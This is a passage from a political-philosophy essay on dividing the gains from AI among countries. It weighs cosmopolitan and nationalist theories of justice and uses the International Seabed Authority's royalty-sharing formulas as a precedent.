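An AI industry is harder to compare to an oil field, because it isn't a natural resource. Beitz's other argument fits it better. He held that trade and investment had made the world a single scheme of cooperation, so the difference principle should apply to everyone in it. (In 1983 he revised this argument and relied instead on moral capacities that all people share, whether or not they cooperate.) A worldwide difference principle would direct the money to the worst off rather than pay everyone $43. Divided among the poorest tenth of the world, $350 billion would come to about $427 each.

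Simon Caney, in *Justice Beyond Borders* (2005), also thinks it unfair for people to have worse prospects because of their nationality. He proposes a worldwide version of Rawls's fair equality of opportunity, which would still let talent affect incomes. This principle supports spending on schools in poor countries more directly than it supports equal cheques.

### Shared institutions and national responsibility

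The political theorist David Miller replies, in *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), that "arbitrary" is ambiguous here. He agrees that people aren't responsible for their nationality, but he denies that this makes it irrelevant to what they should get. Nobody is responsible for being born with a disability either, yet it can be a good reason to give someone more. So the claim about luck doesn't settle whether being fellow citizens is relevant.

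Miller also doubts that anyone can measure equal opportunity across different cultures. We can call two villages' sports facilities roughly equal if one has a football pitch and the other has a tennis court, but it is much harder to compare a village that has a school with one that has a church. Money avoids part of this problem because $43 is the same sum everywhere, although it buys far more in some places than in others.

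His main concern is responsibility, which also matters to Rawls. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls imagines two countries that begin with the same wealth and population. One industrialises and saves, while the other prefers a more leisurely, pastoral life. Decades later, the first is twice as rich. Rawls thinks it would be wrong to tax the first country to help the second. He accepts a duty to assist societies that are too poor to maintain decent institutions, but the duty ends once they can. He also thinks a country's wealth depends mostly on its political culture, and points out that Japan prospered with few natural resources.

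But a child born in the pastoral country never chose the pastoral life. Inside a single country, Rawls doesn't let parents' decisions settle their children's chances, and it is unclear why a parliament's decisions should. Miller answers that members of a nation share the costs of its decisions as well as the benefits. Even if he is right, national responsibility explains little about why some countries lead in AI. If Zambia had voted for an AI industry in 2015, it would still have lacked the money and the chips to build a leading one.

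The philosopher Thomas Nagel gives a different reason for sharing only within a country. In *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), he argues that arbitrary inequalities are unjust only among people who live under the same state. A state forces its citizens to obey its laws and claims to act in their name, so it owes them a justification for the inequalities those laws produce. People elsewhere can claim protection from extreme need, but not a fair share. On this view, a woman who moved from Kenya to Ohio last year can ask for the same dividend as everybody else in Ohio, but her sister who stayed in Kenya cannot.

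But governments also coerce foreigners. If the United States stopped a Kenyan company from buying advanced chips, it would be using force against people who have no vote in its elections. Nagel, writing about immigration controls, replies that a state doesn't impose such rules in the name of the people it keeps out. This seems to me to make matters worse, since a government would then owe less explanation to people who have no say in its decisions than to its own citizens.

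If Nagel is right, his argument supports dividing the money among Americans, but it doesn't show that each of them should get $1,029 instead of the poor getting more. Beitz and Caney have good grounds for rejecting "we were born here" as a defence of the larger payment, but they need a further argument against someone who says that Americans pay the taxes and obey the laws that make the fund possible. Sanders can't easily appeal to those taxes and laws, because he bases the public's claim on the knowledge of all humanity.

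### A resource that belongs to everyone

Governments have already tried to divide something no country owns, the seabed beyond national borders. The United Nations' *Mineral resources* recounts that in 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed treating it as the common heritage of humankind. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea later adopted the idea. Companies that want to collect metal-rich nodules from the floor of the Pacific need a contract with the International Seabed Authority and would pay it royalties for all its member states to share.

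Nobody made the nodules, so they resemble Nozick's manna much more closely than AI does. Yet the treaty requires "equitable" sharing, not equal shares. The sharing must benefit mankind as a whole, regardless of where countries are located, with particular attention to the needs of developing states.

The International Seabed Authority's *Equitable Sharing of Financial and Other Economic Benefits from Deep-Seabed Mining* (2020), a report for its Finance Committee, finds two reasons for sharing in that wording. Joint ownership gives each person in the world an equal claim, and concern for developing countries is a reason to move money towards the poor. The report combines them in a formula:

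a state's share is proportional to its population × (average income per head across all states ÷ its own income per head).

The payment per person therefore falls as income rises. People in a country with a quarter of the average income get four times as much as people in a country with the average. One variant in the report sets a minimum and a maximum share for any state, and another takes the square root of the product, which narrows the differences between states. The table shows the extremes among the 167 member states of the time, and what they would amount to if countries used the formulas to divide $350 billion.

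| Formula | Largest share | Largest payment | Smallest payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population × income weight | 30.78% | $107.7 billion | $13,000 |
| The same, with a minimum and a maximum | 16.31% | $57.1 billion | $3.9 million |
| Square root of the product | 7.78% | $27.2 billion | $9.5 million |

The report takes the strength of the income weight from the way governments divide the costs of the United Nations, and the maximum from the largest contribution any member makes to the Seabed Authority's budget. It doesn't derive either number from the idea of common ownership. A country that thought the United Nations charged it too much could object to both.

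The authority's consultants judged the square-root formula the most equitable of the three because it had the lowest Gini coefficient, 0.63 compared with 0.87 for the original. But they measured inequality between the total amounts that states receive, so giving India and Tuvalu the same amount would count as perfectly equal, even though the report starts from the premise that people have equal claims. The report considered giving each state one claim, adjusted for income, but didn't adopt that approach.

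In an invented example, three countries with populations of 100 million, 36 million and 4 million have $140 million to share, or $1 per person. The average income is $5,000 in the first country and $20,000 in the other two.

| Rule | Per person in the large, poor country | Per person in the medium-sized, richer country | Per person in the small, richer country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population only | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
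| Population × income weight | $1.27 | $0.32 | $0.32 |
| Square root of the product | $1.00 | $0.83 | $2.50 |
| One claim per state, with income weight | $0.93 | $0.65 | $5.83 |
| Equal amounts for each state | $0.47 | $1.30 | $11.67 |

People in the small country are four times as rich as people in the large one, yet they get two and a half times as much under the square-root formula.

### What countries would get

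In 2025 the economist Dale Squires gave the authority a new formula that combines population, a United Nations index of vulnerability, and a weight for inequality of opportunity. This weight estimates how much of a country's income comes from circumstances beyond its control. It closely resembles luck egalitarianism, applied to countries instead of people.

*Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area* (Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet, 2026) reconstructs the formula and estimates each country's royalties from six mines. Greenpeace, which opposes seabed mining, commissioned the paper, and the paper calls for a moratorium. The table gives the estimates in 2018 dollars, and its last column divides each country's payments by its 2024 population.

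| Country | Share of royalties | Yearly payment, 2036–2056 | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 3.3% | $23.6 million | 11 cents |
| Nigeria | 2.7% | $19.2 million | 8 cents |
| South Africa | 1.4% | $10.1 million | 16 cents |
| Democratic Republic of Congo | 1.3% | $9.1 million | 8 cents |
| Tanzania | 0.9% | $6.1 million | 9 cents |
| Zambia | 0.4% | $2.8 million | 13 cents |
| Fiji | 0.1% | $0.7 million | 74 cents |
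| Tuvalu | 0.007% | $52,000 | $5.39 |

These shares are rough at best. In the formula as Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet print it, the weight for unequal opportunity rises with a country's predicted income, while the 2020 income weight falls as income rises. That may be why South Africa gets more than Tanzania, which is much poorer and has slightly more people.

The formula also has to separate a country's luck from its choices, which is at least as hard as separating the developer's talent from their effort. The reconstruction treats life expectancy, schooling, access to electricity and even government efficiency as circumstances. Miller would presumably say that a nation is partly responsible for how well its government works. But a child born there isn't responsible for it, so which factors should count as circumstances depends on whether the claims belong to nations or to people.

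Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet think the formula matters less than the amount of money to share. In their scenario, the six mines sell about $16 billion of metal a year from 2036, and the companies keep 94% of it before their own costs. The authority gets $963 million. It first pays its running costs and compensates developing countries whose mines on land lose business, which they assume will take a quarter of the royalties. About $709 million is left to share.

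A country that depends on call centres for its income could lose much of it to AI, and could ask for similar compensation before countries shared the rest of the gains. Its claim would rest on what it had before AI, so a country that never had call centres couldn't make the same claim.

The International Seabed Authority has not adopted a formula for distributing the income. In July 2025 its Finance Committee took note of Squires's report, and one member proposed another formula. The committee recommended developing a Common Heritage Fund, according to the authority's *Report of the Finance Committee* (2025). The fund would pay for activities such as research and training, and might replace direct payments to states. The authority's Assembly supported developing the fund, but only as one possible way to distribute the income, according to IISD's *ISA Council to Engage in Intersessional Work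 on Deep Sea Mining Code*.

Benefit-sharing was still unresolved after the Council met in March 2026, according to JD Supra's *Deep sea mining in 2026* (2026). In July, Jamaica, Costa Rica, Brazil, Argentina and others insisted that work on the fund not rule out other methods, and suggested a separate agenda item on alternatives (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2026).

Nearly six decades after Pardo's speech, governments that accept common ownership still disagree about what it requires. They have had little reason to hurry, since commercial mining under the authority hasn't begun. The United States never joined the treaty, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining in international waters. A treaty on AI would face the same problem if the country with the leading companies stayed out.

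### Money, computing power or access

Proposals for sharing AI between countries often concern something other than cash. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a 2025 paper by Claire Dennis, Sam Manning and colleagues, distinguishes between sharing the financial proceeds, access to finished systems, and the resources for building AI, such as computing power. The choice affects who gains, because money can go to people who have never used a computer, while access mainly helps those who can already get online. In 2022 the share of people with electricity ranged from 5.4% in one country to 100% in others, according to the World Bank data that Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet use. If a free AI system were worth $100 a year to each person who could use it, the average gain per person would be at most $5.40 in the first country and could reach $100 in the others.

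Computing power gives a country more independence, since its engineers can build systems suited to its own languages and needs. It also costs more to use, because data centres need reliable electricity and trained staff. Computing power that helps a country develop vaccines might also help it develop weapons, so leading states have a reason to prefer sharing access they can monitor.

The reasons for sharing vary just as much. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh appeal to what everyone is owed. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) treats sharing mainly as an incentive. States that aren't at the forefront of AI might sign a safety treaty if they received AI resources and technology in return. Under a related proposal, members would restrict trade in AI products with non-members. The paper also cites Dennis and her colleagues' suggestion that sharing may appeal to leading states that want a larger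 share of the world market.

An incentive only has to be large enough to persuade a country to sign. A country that could build dangerous systems on its own can therefore hold out for more than one that couldn't, much as Matthew got more evenings with his trumpet because he had the better threat. Dividing the gains this way may be sensible for the sake of safety, but it would give the least to countries with no AI industry, which are often the poorest.

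Some governments are focusing on keeping the gains at home. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes Canada's public computing programme, which aims to support Canadian research and keep the economic value of AI discoveries in the country. The paper warns that if markets or national security determine how the value of AI-driven science is distributed, it will go to a few rich companies and technologically dominant states. It suggests that countries could still work together without giving up their secrets. For example, two national AI systems might jointly develop a vaccine using methods that let them compute with each other's genetic data without seeing it, though they would still have to agree who got the first doses.

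### Does sharing entrench the leading powers?

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, expect most sharing to strengthen the United States and China. Both countries can offer AI to win allies and customers, much as they offer foreign aid, and poorer countries then have to choose a supplier. Wiaterek and Snoeij think this could matter more than aid does, because fewer middle-sized powers can offer an alternative.

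They also point to the poor record of past commitments to share benefits between countries. Developing countries have supplied genetic samples for research under international agreements, but have usually not received the resulting medicines. Governments declared that space exploration should benefit all humankind, but most of the benefits have gone to countries that could afford rockets.

The danger is greatest when a country's share comes as access. Suppose the outsider's country receives free use of the developer's system, worth 30 units a year, and rebuilds its hospitals and tax offices around it. The three people have equal gains on paper, but the developer's government can threaten to cut off the service in a trade dispute, and the outsider's government can't make a similar threat. A cash payment of 30 units would leave the outsider's country freer, at least once the money had arrived,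 and its own data centre might leave it freer still. Relational egalitarians such as Anderson would have good reason to prefer a smaller gain that nobody else could cut off.

A defender of strategic sharing can reply that the likely alternative is no sharing. Wiaterek and Snoeij themselves say that global fairness barely influences decisions. They list four obstacles: governments treat AI as a national security issue, countries lack common rules for access and intellectual property, companies see little profit in poorer markets, and those markets often lack the necessary skills and infrastructure. A hospital that gets a useful diagnostic system from a self-interested donor is better off than one that gets nothing. This is a reason to accept such offers, preferably from more than one supplier, but it doesn't make the resulting shares fair.

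Wiaterek and Snoeij would rather poorer countries bargained for better terms. They suggest that India could take the lead, because it was OpenAI's second-largest market when they wrote and could demand the means to build its own advanced systems. That might work well for India, but Zambia, which is poorer and has about 21 million people, has far less to bargain with. Being born in a small country is as much a matter of luck as being born in a poor one. Zambia could join a regional alliance, but its members would then need a rule for dividing whatever they won.
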